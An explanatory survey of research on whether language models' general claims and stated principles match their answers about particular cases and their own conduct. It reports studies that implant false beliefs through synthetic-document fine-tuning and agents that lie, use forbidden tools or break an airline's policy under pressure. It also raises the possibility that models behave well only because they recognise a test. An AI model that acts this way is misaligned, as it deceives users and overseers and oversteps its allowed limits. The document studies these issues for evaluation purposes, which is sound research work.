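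The correlations overstate the effect of similarity because they cover members and outsiders together, and a robin is more like a bird than a cabinet is. A model whose answers depended only on membership would still show some correlation with similarity. Membership and similarity are even more closely linked under the measure based on human choices, because Rodriguez and colleagues represented each kind by the average of its members.

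On average, the models favoured yes for members of a kind, even dissimilar ones, and did so more strongly for similar members. They seldom favoured yes for non-members, though Llama 3 did for similar ones under the human measure of similarity. Membership seems to have decided most answers, while similarity affected how strongly the models favoured them. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the same may be true of people. Sloman's experiments can't settle that, because he never asked about non-members that resemble the kind, such as bats when the kind is birds.

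A model that wrongly answers "no" in this test isn't necessarily contradicting itself. "Birds are daxable" is a generic statement, which allows exceptions, so a model could accept it and treat penguins as an exception. The score also doesn't distinguish a model that fails to extend the property from one that has misclassified the animal.

### Looking for membership inside the model

A model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each layer for each token. Rodriguez and colleagues looked for a part of these activations that represents the judgement "B is a kind of A" and determines whether the model answers yes.

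The researchers tell the model that birds are daxable and ask whether orchids are, and it answers no. When they ask about robins instead, it answers yes. They then rerun the orchid question, replacing part of the model's activations with the corresponding part from the robin question. If that part encodes the model's judgement of whether something is a bird, the model should now answer yes about orchids.

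The right part is hard to find because a judgement can be spread over thousands of numbers. The researchers used distributed alignment search, which learns new axes for the activations so that a judgement spread over many numbers may lie along a few axes. They trained it on 3,000 of their questions and tested it on the rest. At the best location, the replacement produced the predicted answer in 80 to 90% of cases. In Mistral and the larger Gemma, the best locations were around the last token of the second noun, in layers 10 to 20.

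A learning procedure this flexible might find a pattern almost anywhere. As a check, Rodriguez and colleagues trained it to produce the irrelevant words "chart" and "view" in place of yes and no. It always did worse with these words, which suggests that the main result reflects something in the models.

Rodriguez and colleagues then tested pairs involving members unlike their kind and outsiders that resemble it. If the procedure had isolated membership alone, these pairs should have been no harder than the others. But the success rate fell from 86–90% to 81–85% with the measure based on word use, and from 80–85% to 63–67% with the one based on human choices. The researchers conclude that the models' representations entangle membership with similarity.

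Classification mistakes may also explain at least some of the drop. The researchers scored each replacement against the correct classification rather than the model's own. If a model wrongly classifies a headlight as a vehicle, it will fail on that pair even if it relies only on its own classifications. Such mistakes are most likely with these harder pairs. To separate the explanations, an experimenter could first ask the model which things belong to which kind, then keep only the pairs it classifies correctly. Sloman could rule out such mistakes because his participants agreed that penguins are birds.

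### Facts that a model learns in training

In all these experiments, the general fact was in the question. The model in the orca exchange had to recall the general fact from training, and recall can fail in ways that reasoning from text in the prompt doesn't.

The best-known example is the reversal curse, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. They further trained (fine-tuned) models on statements about invented people of the form "A is B". The models could complete these statements but couldn't answer questions that started from B. Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about many real celebrities and their parents. It named the parent correctly 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother but not her son. Models can answer the reversed question when the original statement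 is in the prompt.

These results are from old models, and the orca question doesn't require a reversal, because it goes from the orca to whales and from whales to their ancestors, the order in which a textbook would state both facts. The results are still relevant because a model may have learned a fact and still not retrieve it from every starting point. "Where did the orca's ancestors live?" doesn't mention whales, so a model that answers at once has to recall that orcas are whales without writing it down.

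In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2025) gave models invented facts and hierarchies of categories, so that earlier training couldn't help. Some models were fine-tuned on the material, while others had it in the conversation. With the same information, the models that had it in the conversation generally drew several kinds of inference more flexibly, including simple deductions. One exception was reversals, which fine-tuned models could manage when these belonged to a larger body of connected facts.

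Lampinen and colleagues then had a model write out inferences from the training material and added these to the material before fine-tuning, which improved the results. This suggests that the models could draw the inferences from text but had trouble drawing them from facts stored in their weights. The method works partly by adding particular conclusions to the training text, so a model's correct answer about an instance may come from one of those conclusions rather than from the general fact.

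The 2026 tests by Sadhu and colleagues required GPT-5.1 and other recent models to pass properties down a hierarchy. The tests gave every rule in the conversation, so they don't show how well the same models extend general facts learned in training.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied how far a newly learned fact spreads. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, into Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Another was that gravity follows an inverse cube law, which would make it weaken faster with distance than it does. They compared putting a persuasive text in the prompt, directly editing the weights thought to hold the old fact, and fine-tuning the model on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with as many ordinary web pages. The synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, were written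 as if the claim were true.

The researchers tested whether the models used the claim when nobody mentioned it. They asked a model with the false belief about cakes to write a recipe page, write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses.

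Models given the false claim in a prompt and models trained on synthetic documents both used it widely, though less in practical tasks when the claim was blatantly false. Editing the weights directly often changed one consequence of a claim and left others as they were. Only the models trained on documents usually kept to the claim under pressure, for example when the researchers told them they had been trained on something false. Some effects extended to distant topics, as when the belief about gravity changed a model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

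The gravity claim is also the closest parallel here to the orca exchange. A law of gravity is a universal claim, and each physics problem about two bodies is an instance of it. The trained model used the inverse cube law to solve such problems. Yet when the researchers showed it a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong, it could identify the law as false. This reverses the orca problem, because the model applied a general claim to particular cases but rejected the claim itself.

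This model had learned the true law from a vast amount of earlier text, and the new documents hadn't erased it. The request to find errors may have led the model to use the true law, while an ordinary problem led it to use the new one. That fits the view that belief is fragmented. It also means that a model can fail to extend an implanted claim because older knowledge competes with it, rather than because the model is weak at inference.

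The successes also need careful interpretation, because each set of documents came from a detailed description of the imaginary world that included some of the claim's implications. A model that writes about hotter bakery kitchens may have inferred this from the oven temperature, or it may have read something similar in the documents. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents spread a claim much better than paraphrases of a single description. More variety gives a model more to generalise from, but it also makes the consequences more likely to appear in the training text.

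### Whether a model can learn what "all" means

A model that fails to extend a universal claim to its instances may never have learned what such a claim means. *Limits for learning with Language Models* (Asher, Bhar and colleagues, 2023) argues that no language model, however large, can fully learn that meaning.

Asher and colleagues' proof uses lists that describe each object in a world, such as "a₁ is blue, a₂ is blue, a₃ is not blue". A learner has to tell the lists that fit the sentence "Everything is blue" from those that don't. To master "every", it must do this for lists of any length, including infinite ones. They say that a model effectively learns the concept if, after a finite amount of training, the probability it gives a list, on the hypothesis that everything is blue, exceeds a fixed threshold α exactly when the list fits.

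The first version of the proof relies on the fact that models calculate the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its successive parts. Suppose a model gives each further "is blue" a probability of 0.9. A list of n blue objects then has probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.48 for seven objects and about 0.005 for fifty. Whatever the threshold, the probability of a long enough list falls below it, even though every object listed is blue.

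This is correct, but the definition of learning requires something that a competent judge doesn't need. Any particular long text is improbable. A judge can decide whether a list fits by comparing hypotheses. If objects were blue or not blue at random, seven blue ones would have a probability of 0.5⁷, or 0.008, so the list favours "everything is blue" by a factor of about 61. With fifty objects the factor is in the trillions. A longer list of blue objects is therefore stronger evidence, even though it is less probable. A model can also give a long list a tiny probability as a piece of text and still be nearly certain to answer yes when asked whether everything on it is blue.

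The second version, which doesn't depend on multiplying probabilities, assumes that the learner begins with no preference among hypotheses and revises its beliefs only through evidence. After fifty blue objects, "everything is blue" fits the evidence, but so does "the first fifty objects are blue and the next one isn't". A learner with no initial preference has no reason to choose the first. The same argument applies to a child, who also couldn't generalise from that starting point. Learners who do generalise must favour some patterns over others from the start, and the proof doesn't show that language models lack such a preference.

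Asher and colleagues describe their assumptions as mild but say they don't know what happens under different ones. They haven't examined restrictions on what a word like "every" could mean. Their learner is given only lists of coloured objects, whereas a language model's training data includes textbooks that state the rule for "every" and proofs that use it.

Even if the proof applied, it couldn't explain a mistake about the orca. A model would treat "everything" as covering lists only up to some length n, so it could accept that all Fs are G while denying that the next F is. That would be a real failure to see what a universal claim commits one to. But the proof doesn't give n for any model, and the limit would appear only with very long lists, whereas the orca question involves one rule and one well-known animal.

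The accompanying experiments are small and used models that are now outdated. BERT-large judged five two-object lists correctly when both objects had the colour in question, and all five incorrectly when one didn't. RoBERTa-large accepted all nine uniform lists but recognised only 4 of the 53 mixed ones, and those 4 had at most four objects each. Answering yes every time would have scored almost as well. ChatGPT did better but sometimes declared a whole list blue when the colour of one item wasn't specified. These errors don't show that the cause is the one given in the proof.

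### One model trained on many authors

Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, explain how a language model could give inconsistent answers without misunderstanding any word. A model learns from the writings of many people. If its confidence in each sentence follows the share of writers who affirm that sentence, its answers can be inconsistent even though every writer was consistent.

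Three imaginary authors are enough to produce the orca exchange. Author A accepts the rule about all whales and believes that the orca is a whale, so A concludes that the orca's ancestors lived on land. Author B accepts the rule but thinks that the orca isn't a whale and that its ancestors never lived on land. Author C thinks that the orca is a whale but an exception, and so rejects the rule.

| | All whales have land-living ancestors | The orca is a whale | The orca has land-living ancestors |
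|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every row is consistent except the last, where the majority accepts the rule and the membership premise by two to one but rejects the instance by two to one. Political philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. It can arise only where three or more sentences cannot all be true but any smaller selection of them could all be true, as with the three answers about the orca.

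If a model always gave the majority's answer, it would contradict itself every time. If it sampled each answer in a separate conversation, in proportion to the votes, it would contradict itself 8 times in 27. In a single conversation, it might do so less often, because the first two answers make the text resemble A's writing, and A's next sentence affirms the instance.

The majority's answers are inconsistent, but the shares of the vote are coherent as probabilities. The rule gets 2/3, the premise 2/3 and the instance 1/3. The lowest coherent credence in the instance is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3, so there is no shortfall. The shares are coherent for any number of consistent authors, if each has a view on all three sentences.

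This limits the cases the explanation can cover. An author who denies the instance must reject either the rule or the premise. If 10% of authors reject the rule and 20% reject the premise, at most 30% can deny the instance, so the majority views will be consistent with one another. For majorities to accept the rule and the premise but deny the instance, the two groups of dissenters must together make up more than half of the authors. That much dissent is plausible for a disputed moral or political generalisation but unlikely for the ancestry of whales.

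However, real authors don't give their views on everything. Suppose 90% of the writers who discuss whale evolution affirm the rule, and 90% of those who discuss the classification of orcas call them whales. If only a few writers mention the ancestors of orcas, and 60% of them get it wrong, a model could learn credences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4. The coherent minimum for the third is 0.8, so this model has a shortfall of 0.4 even though no author has contradicted herself.

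Betz and Richardson tested the idea on a small scale. They simulated societies of authors who each held consistent beliefs about the order of some items and wrote argumentative texts in a simple artificial language. The beliefs of language models trained from scratch on these texts roughly matched the share of authors who held each belief, especially when few authors withheld judgement. The models' beliefs were also inconsistent about as often, and about as badly, as the societies' collective opinions.

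Most of the models were overconfident, with degrees of belief closer to 0 or 1 than the vote shares were. This can also make a model's degrees of belief incoherent when the shares are coherent. If a model learned 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 from the three authors in the table, instead of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, it would have a shortfall of 0.4. So a measured shortfall doesn't rule out aggregation as the source of a contradiction.

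Betz and Richardson leave open how far this applies to models like GPT-3, because their artificial language is much simpler than English. Aggregation can't be the full explanation. Nobody has written about which animals are daxable, so the models that Rodriguez and colleagues tested can't have absorbed a disagreement about it. Post-training also makes a model less like the average author, because developers reward some answers and discourage others.

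An evaluator could test for this effect by choosing general claims on which writers disagree to different degrees and checking whether contradictions are most common where writers disagree most. If similarity is the main cause, contradictions should instead be most common for unusual members of a category, such as penguins among birds, even when everyone who writes about them agrees.

Betz and Richardson also reduced the inconsistencies by repeatedly giving a model a few sentences it tended to believe, letting it write out what followed from them, and training it on the result. Its beliefs became much more consistent and eventually stabilized. In the orca case, such a process could lead a model to accept the instance, but it could equally lead it to conclude that the orca isn't a whale.

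## Whether stated principles and self-descriptions fit particular choices

So far the general claims have mostly been about things like whales and gravity. Evaluators care at least as much about claims such as "Lying is wrong" and "I never reveal private data". Contrary cases don't always count against these claims in the way they count against the claim about whales. A model that says lying is wrong can approve of a particular lie without contradicting itself, and a model that says it never reveals private data can reveal a customer's address without having said anything inconsistent about privacy.

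### Principles, rules and predictions

"Lying is wrong" is a moral principle, and "It would be wrong to tell this customer that the part is in stock when it isn't" is an instance of it. A model that states the principle but judges this lie acceptable may be inconsistent, depending on whether the principle was meant to allow exceptions. If the model calls the lie wrong and tells it anyway, its judgements are consistent but it acts against them, as people often do.

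A model's statement "I never reveal private data" can express either a rule or a prediction. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe explained a similar difference in *Intention* (1957) with a man who buys groceries from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's basket doesn't match his own list, he has made a mistake in his shopping, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the mistake is in that list. The model's rule is like the shopper's list and its prediction is like the detective's, so a leak would break the rule without making it false but would show that the prediction was false.

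| General claim | An instance | What a contrary case shows |
|---|---|---|
| Principle: "Lying is wrong" | "This lie is wrong" | An inconsistency, if the model meant the principle strictly and judges the lie acceptable |
| Rule: "I am never to reveal private data" | "I must not reveal this address" | A broken rule, if the model reveals the address |
| Prediction: "I will never reveal private data" | "I will not reveal this address if the user insists" | A false prediction, if the model reveals the address |

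If the model revealed the address only because it mistook a customer's home for a shop, that mistake may excuse breaking the rule. But the prediction was still false, because it was about the model's behavior, not its intentions.

### Principles that other considerations can outweigh

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross argued that moral principles state what counts for or against an act, not what one must do in the end. Suppose a woman has promised to meet a friend for lunch and comes across a road accident on the way. She should stay and help, even though this breaks her promise. But the promise still counts for something, and she owes her friend an explanation. Ross called such duties prima facie. Many philosophers now prefer "pro tanto", which means "to that extent", because "prima facie" suggests the duty might turn out not to exist.

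Let L stand for being a lie, W for being wrong all things considered, and R for having something that counts morally against it. The strict principle and Ross's version are

∀x (Lx → Wx)

∀x (Lx → Rx)

Ross's version also covers every lie without exception, but it implies only that something counts against each one. A model that accepts it can consistently say that a lie to a frightened patient is right all things considered, but it would contradict itself if it said that nothing counts against the lie.

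Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, rejects even Ross's version. He argues that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing in another. For example, if I borrow a book from you, I normally have a reason to return it. But if I then discover that you stole it from the library, Dancy thinks I have no reason at all to give it back to you. Likewise, there may be no reason against bluffing in a card game. On this view, "Lying is wrong" is at best a generic, and a harmless bluff doesn't refute it.

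One objection is that a principle that never constrains what its holder decides commits her to nothing. Imagine a company that says safety comes first, but finds something more important whenever safety would cost money. Ross can answer that his principle, unlike the company's slogan, decides the cases in which nothing outweighs the reason against lying. With Ox for "something outweighs what counts against x", it implies

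∀x ((Lx ∧ ¬Ox) → Wx)

The principle that lying is wrong unless something outweighs the reason against it would be empty if "something outweighs it" only meant that the person holding the principle had decided to allow the lie. Anyone who holds it has to be able to name what outweighs that reason, and to give it similar weight in similar cases. If a model approves of a lie that protects a surprise party but condemns one that hides a refugee from killers, it must point to some other difference between the cases, because a life matters far more than a surprise. Particularists can make nearly the same demand, since they should be able to explain what makes an innocent lie different from other lies.

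### Conflicts among answers about one situation

In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) looked for conflicts in models' answers to moral questions. They wrote four scenarios. In one, a dying woman with dementia wakes every morning and asks for her husband, who died five years ago. Her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. For each scenario, the researchers wrote three questions in the spirit of each of three ethical theories: deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties; utilitarianism, which judges them by their results; and virtue ethics, which considers the character of the person acting.

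Three small open-weight models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B) answered each question separately. Software agents based on Gemini, working with human annotators, translated the answers into modal logic, which has symbols for what is necessary, possible, obligatory or permitted. The researchers compared each model's three answers within a school, two at a time. For the duty-based questions about the woman with dementia, 7 of the 9 pairs conflicted (78%), the highest rate the paper reports. Across all scenarios and schools, the individual scores add up to 19 conflicting pairs out of 108, or about 18%.

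The worked examples suggest that some of these conflicts aren't contradictions. Llama was asked in one question about lying to the mother and in another about telling her the truth. It answered the first by saying that the lie could be a justifiable act of compassion, and that its correctness depended on motives and consequences. It answered the second by saying that correctness depended on weighing honesty against unnecessary harm, with the long-term effects in mind. The translation includes

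M ↔ B

M ↔ O(W ∧ E)

M concerns whether the choice is morally correct, and B says that the decision is based on motives and consequences. W stands for weighing honesty against harm, E for considering long-term effects, and O for "it is obligatory that". Nokhiz and colleagues point out that if both formulas hold, B and O(W ∧ E) must be equivalent, although B describes a fact and O(W ∧ E) an obligation. That is a strange result, but both formulas can be true, for example when M, B and O(W ∧ E) are all true. Ross would probably say that both answers weigh the same two duties.

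In the library scenario, a manager has to divide money between busy branches and small ones. Llama called funding the small branches "morally justifiable" and the "morally correct decision", and the translation turned this into an obligation, which conflicted with Llama's other answer that favouring the busy branches could be justifiable too. But if "correct" only means acceptable, both choices can be correct. The models were also never asked to state their principles before judging the case, so the experiment doesn't test a general claim against a particular case.

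### Whether models weigh values steadily

If a model's principles are pro tanto, its judgements depend on how it weighs them. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models' choices could come from any ranking of values. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and versions of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, read pairs of short descriptions of someone violating a value such as loyalty, fairness or physical care, and had to say which violation was worse. A ranking must be transitive, so if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A must be worse than C.

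The pairs came in six blocks, from severe violations to mild ones, and each model saw every block in two presentation orders, giving 60 sets of choices. In 36 sets, a single ranking agreed with the model's more probable answer on every pair. Only 8 sets still fitted a single ranking when the researchers required a probability of at least 90%, and 13 fitted a mixture of several rankings.

36 out of 60 is still far more than chance would produce. Seven kinds of violation make 21 pairs, and if a coin decided each pair, the results would fit a single ranking with probability

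7! / 2²¹ = 5,040 / 2,097,152 ≈ 0.0024

So most of these choices have some structure, though it is unstable. Ross denied that duties have a fixed ranking, so he could accept different rankings for mild and severe violations. A change that comes only from reversing the order of the options is harder to defend. In 26 of the 30 comparisons, reversing the order changed the model's ranking or the way its choices failed to fit one. In one of Grok's blocks, violations of physical care went from worst to second least bad.

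Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's choices over all 12 of its sets. The averages for four of the five models fitted a neat ranking, with physical care at the top and loyalty at the bottom. But GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok did not follow this ranking in any individual set, so an evaluator who published the average would misdescribe how they chose. The models answered without reasoning first, and reasoning might have made their choices more consistent.

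In *Right vs. Right*, Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024) found a stronger preference in models that are now out of date. One of their 1,730 dilemmas concerns a woman who learns that her brother is cheating on his wife. The more consistent models chose truth over loyalty 93.48% of the time, counting only dilemmas where a model gave the same answer to all four wordings. A model with this record could say that truth matters more than loyalty and still choose loyalty in the remaining cases, as long as it had good reasons there. The figure probably overstates how firm the preference was, because it leaves out the dilemmas where the models' answers changed with the wording.

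### From an abstract value to a concrete case

A model can't apply a principle about lying unless it recognises that something is a lie. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, studied this kind of recognition inside six small open models. They chose ten values, including equality, curiosity and courage, and trained a probe for each. A probe is a simple formula that calculates a score from the model's activations for a token:

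P(x) = max(0, w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, and the researchers adjusted w and b until the scores matched GPT-4o's ratings of how relevant each word was to the value. They trained the curiosity probe only on abstract passages, about half of them about curiosity. They then used it on stories, including one that never uses the word "curiosity", in which children find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it. The probes generally scored stories about their own value higher than stories about other values, and the same was true of written reasoning about decisions. These models therefore represent an abstract value and concrete examples of it in partly the same way.

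To test whether the representation affects what a model does, the researchers added a multiple of w to the model's activations as it read. A larger multiple made the model more likely to judge that a story involved the value and to choose the action that fitted it. The same change had no clear effect on judgements about abstract passages. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors. A simpler explanation, which they also mention, is that the models already found nearly every abstract passage clearly relevant or clearly irrelevant. They had removed such clear-cut cases from the tests with concrete events, so only those tests left much room for judgements to change.

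The experiment tests recognition and influence, not what a model would assert. A model might recognise that a hiring decision involves equality without holding that equality matters.

### What a model predicts about itself

Evaluators can check a model's predictions about its own conduct more easily than its moral principles, because they can compare the predictions with what it does. Blandfort and Pawar did this for nine models, three of which they ran with reasoning both on and off. They divided each of their nine evaluations into conditions, such as academic subjects in the test of whether a model gives up correct answers under pushback. In that test, the correlation between predicted and measured rates shows whether the model gives up correct answers most often in the subjects where it predicted it would.

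The table separates a model's knowledge of itself from its knowledge of AI systems in general. Each row compares four ways of predicting a model's rates. The first three use answers from models given the exact questions, and the fourth uses measured behaviour.

| Evaluation | Its answers about itself | Its answers about capable AI agents | Other models' answers about themselves | Other models' measured behaviour |
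|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering exam questions correctly | +0.43 | +0.40 | +0.62 | +0.83 |
| Giving way to pushback | +0.37 | +0.43 | +0.43 | +0.67 |
| Lying under pressure | +0.20 | +0.37 | +0.17 | +0.73 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.28 | +0.46 |
| Breaking an airline's policy | +0.11 | −0.09 | +0.24 | −0.09 |
| Average of all nine | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 | +0.53 |

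On average, other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did. This comparison understates a model's self-knowledge, because the third column averages several models' answers, which cancels some of their individual errors. A fairer comparison uses one model's answers at a time. Those answers correlated at +0.27 with the same model's behaviour and at +0.25 with other models' behaviour, a difference of only 0.02.

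Asking models about "you" rather than about AI agents in general did change how high their predicted rates were. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates for themselves that were 0.15 lower when they saw only a description, and 0.09 lower when they saw the exact questions. In the forbidden-tool test, models gave constant denials when asked about any named model, but their answers about agents in general varied usefully with the situation.

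A model can't show special knowledge of itself if all models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of a model's measurable behaviour was specific to it:

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. With r = 0.4 and c = 0.8, the share is 0.75. The share was only about 0.04 for exam questions, so the models' poor self-knowledge on those questions means little.

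The share was about 0.97 in the tests of whether an agent follows a policy. These tests also come closest to checking a general rule against particular cases. The model acts for an airline and has about 1,300 words of policy, along with tools that can change entries in a test database. A simulated customer keeps demanding something the policy forbids. Eleven of the twelve model settings broke the policy at least sometimes, and the correlation between the models' predictions about themselves and their violations was only +0.11. That correlation rests on only seven conditions, and when predicting, the models saw only the start of each long exchange, which makes prediction hard for anyone.

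A correlation also can't show that a model is right when it predicts it will never do something. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 took no harmful action in scenarios that gave them an opportunity to blackmail someone, leak documents or let a person die. Each setting had 480 runs, 20 in each of 24 conditions. Because the rates were always zero, there was no variation to predict, and Blandfort and Pawar left these results out of the correlations, even though a prediction of 0% would have been right every time.

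When something doesn't happen in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. For 480 runs, that is about 0.6%. This supports "I would hardly ever do that in situations like these" better than "I would never do that". The rate could also be higher outside tests, since the researchers couldn't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised a test.

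### Whether a self-description settles a model's choices

A self-description may be true and still leave most particular choices open. In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) tested whether a model's description of itself contains enough information for another model to make the same choices. Ten models chose between two options on each of 110 questions. In one question, the choice was between a memorable rounded figure for a headline and the exact, awkward one. The models then described themselves in about 100, 500 or 2,000 words, and the researchers gave each description as instructions to other models and to a fresh copy of the model that wrote it.

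They scored the match between two sets of choices from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means the same probabilities on every question, and 0 means opposite answers, each given with certainty, on every question. Weak matches can still score high. If one model always picks an option and the other picks it half the time, the score for that question is 0.69.

| Text given to the model | Another model's match with the author | A fresh copy's match with the author |
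|---|---|---|
| Generic instructions | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| The author's 500-word self-description | 0.875 | 0.918 |
| Unrelated prose of similar length | 0.883 | about 0.95 |
| The author's answers to all 110 questions | 0.960 | 0.960 |

On average, reading the author's self-description made other models slightly less like the author. It also moved a copy of the author away from its usual choices, by more than unrelated prose did. The last row comes from only three models, which matched one another at 0.863 under generic instructions. It shows that other models could copy the author's choices when the text listed them.

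Longer descriptions didn't help, and neither did telling the reader to answer as the described model would. Descriptions based on the author's recorded choices did no better than descriptions from introspection. One self-description, by Gemma 4 31B, did affect choices, but not as intended. It said that a system like it should say that it has no preferences, and a fresh copy that read this often declined to choose.

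Models can still apply a general description to particular questions, as Babu and colleagues showed with three policies of about 150 words. One of them favours caution, human oversight and the consensus view, and none mentions a test question. Models that followed a policy made distinctive choices and then described themselves. Other models that read those descriptions moved towards those choices by 0.185 on average, nearly as much as when they read the policy itself (0.198). When they read ordinary self-descriptions, the change on the same questions was −0.010. That last figure isn't strictly comparable with the other two, because the policies had moved the first models' choices much further from the readers' usual ones and so left more room for improvement.

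Babu and colleagues don't conclude that the ordinary descriptions were false. Suppose a model truthfully writes that it values accuracy and clear communication. Accuracy favours the exact figure for the headline, and clarity may favour the rounded one. Each value counts towards a choice but can be outweighed, and the description doesn't specify how the model weighs them, so neither choice would contradict it.

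### When stated values do predict choices

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which are what people say they want, from revealed preferences, which are what their choices show they want. Blandfort and Pawar cite four studies that found persistent gaps between models' statements and their behaviour. They also cite five studies (first authors Katarina Slama, Tim Hua, Yu Ying Chiu, Mantas Mazeika and Richard Ren) in which stated preferences or values predicted behaviour in particular settings.

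Both results can be right, partly because Blandfort and Pawar also asked whether a model's behaviour could be predicted equally well without consulting it. They say neither group of studies included that comparison. Suppose nearly every assistant says it refuses to help with burglary, and nearly every assistant does refuse. Each assistant's statement then predicts its behaviour, but so does any other assistant's. The statement is enough for a customer who only wants to know whether a product will refuse, but it doesn't help a company choose between two models that say the same thing.

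Blandfort and Pawar also found that models' answers correlated more strongly with their behaviour when the models were given only descriptions and asked to choose between two situations (+0.22) than when they were asked directly about rates (+0.04). A model that answers 0% to every question about misconduct may still rank some situations as more tempting than others.

Models can also describe values they received in writing more easily than values they acquired in training, as the policies in Babu and colleagues' experiment show. Similarly, Yuan and colleagues found that an explicit statement such as "Truth is more important than Loyalty" guided their older models' choices better than examples did. But a written rule doesn't guarantee good conduct under pressure, since the airline agents broke their policy even though they had its text available.

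Statements also predict behaviour best when they are about as specific as the behaviour. The psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein reached this conclusion about people in a 1977 review. For example, someone's attitude to recycling glass is a better guide to whether she recycles her bottles than her attitude to the environment in general. Blandfort and Pawar found something similar when they trained four models on records of their own behaviour. Training on rates for whole conditions improved the models' answers about such rates, but not the predictions they made from the exact questions. The training also changed how the models behaved, so their new answers partly described their behaviour before training.

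## How to test general and particular claims against each other

When a model accepts a general claim but denies an instance of it, an evaluator has to rule out several ordinary explanations. The model may have treated "all" as allowing exceptions, or it may not classify the case as a member of the kind. It may have made an error in one run out of twenty, or it may tend to answer "no" whatever the question. The following protocol checks for each of these, using the claim about whales as an example. It combines steps that researchers have mostly used separately.

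### The protocol

1. Fix the reading of the general sentence. The evaluator asks whether all whale species alive today, without exception, have ancestors that lived on land. In a new conversation, she asks whether one living whale species without such ancestors would make that claim false. If the model says it wouldn't, its "all" tolerates exceptions, and a denied instance needn't contradict it. She should also avoid sentences about a kind as a whole. An example in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* is "Potatoes were first cultivated in South America", which is true of the potato as a crop but not of the potatoes in this year's Polish harvest.

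2. Ask the model for the membership premise. "Is the orca a whale?" gets its own conversation. If the evaluator took the answer from a zoology book, any conflict would be partly between the model and the book. When the model usually answers no, she leaves that species out of the score and records a disagreement about classification.

3. Choose four sorts of instance before seeing any answers. She needs typical members (the blue whale), atypical ones (the orca), narrow descriptions ("solitary old male sperm whales near Antarctica") and alternative names ("killer whale"). People often accept a claim about all sofas and reject it for uncomfortable handmade ones, so a test with only typical members would miss a common kind of error. Each narrow description or alternative name needs its plain counterpart in the set. Otherwise she can't tell whether the model has trouble with the wording or with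 the animal.

4. Ask each question in a new conversation, with any memory feature off. Otherwise the evaluator won't learn what the model says to a user who asks only about the orca.

5. Ask the questions again in one conversation. This shows whether the model can draw the conclusion when it has both premises in view. The evaluator should put the general question first in half the runs and last in the other half, because a model that has just denied the instance may qualify the general claim to match.

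6. Repeat every question in the same words, at the settings that ordinary users get. If a model slips 5% of the time, an estimate from 10 runs will typically be off by about 7 percentage points, and one from 30 runs by about 4. Paraphrases belong in a separate comparison, because a small change of wording can change the meaning.

7. Include non-instances and negated questions. The whale shark isn't a whale and its ancestors never lived on land, so a model that says yes to everything will get it wrong. A seal wouldn't work here, since its ancestors did live on land. A negated question, such as "Is it false that the orca has ancestors that lived on land?", catches a model that favours one word over the other.

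8. Show the model the conflict. In a new conversation, the evaluator lists its three answers in varying order, asks whether they can all be true, and asks which it would withdraw if not. She records whether it gives up the general claim, the membership premise, the denial or nothing. As a control, she asks the same thing about three answers that are compatible, because some models change an answer whenever a user questions it. The model's choice shows which claim it gives up most readily. It doesn't show a lasting correction.

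### Checking for a bias towards "yes" or "no"

People who answer surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they read. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested whether five older models do the same. Each question was about a legal text and came in several forms. A neutral form asked whether a clause was valid or void, and others asked "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

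Braun concludes that in English the models are biased towards the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. He bases this on a comparison between the number of "no" answers and the number of times a model chose the second option in the neutral version. But in answer to "Do you disagree?", "no" means the first option, so the comparison can't separate a bias towards the word from a change of judgement. The neutral version also always listed the same option first, and a model may favour whichever option comes first.

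A more direct check compares a model's answers to the two opposite questions in each pair. A consistent model would say yes to exactly one of them, so half of its answers would be "yes". The following shares are calculated from Braun's counts for the 3,394 English questions.

| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Share of "yes" over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,279 | 2,004 | 63% |
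| Mistral Small 24B | 1,416 | 2,660 | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2,557 | 1,789 | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,289 | 3,125 | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 1,417 | 1,918 | 49% |

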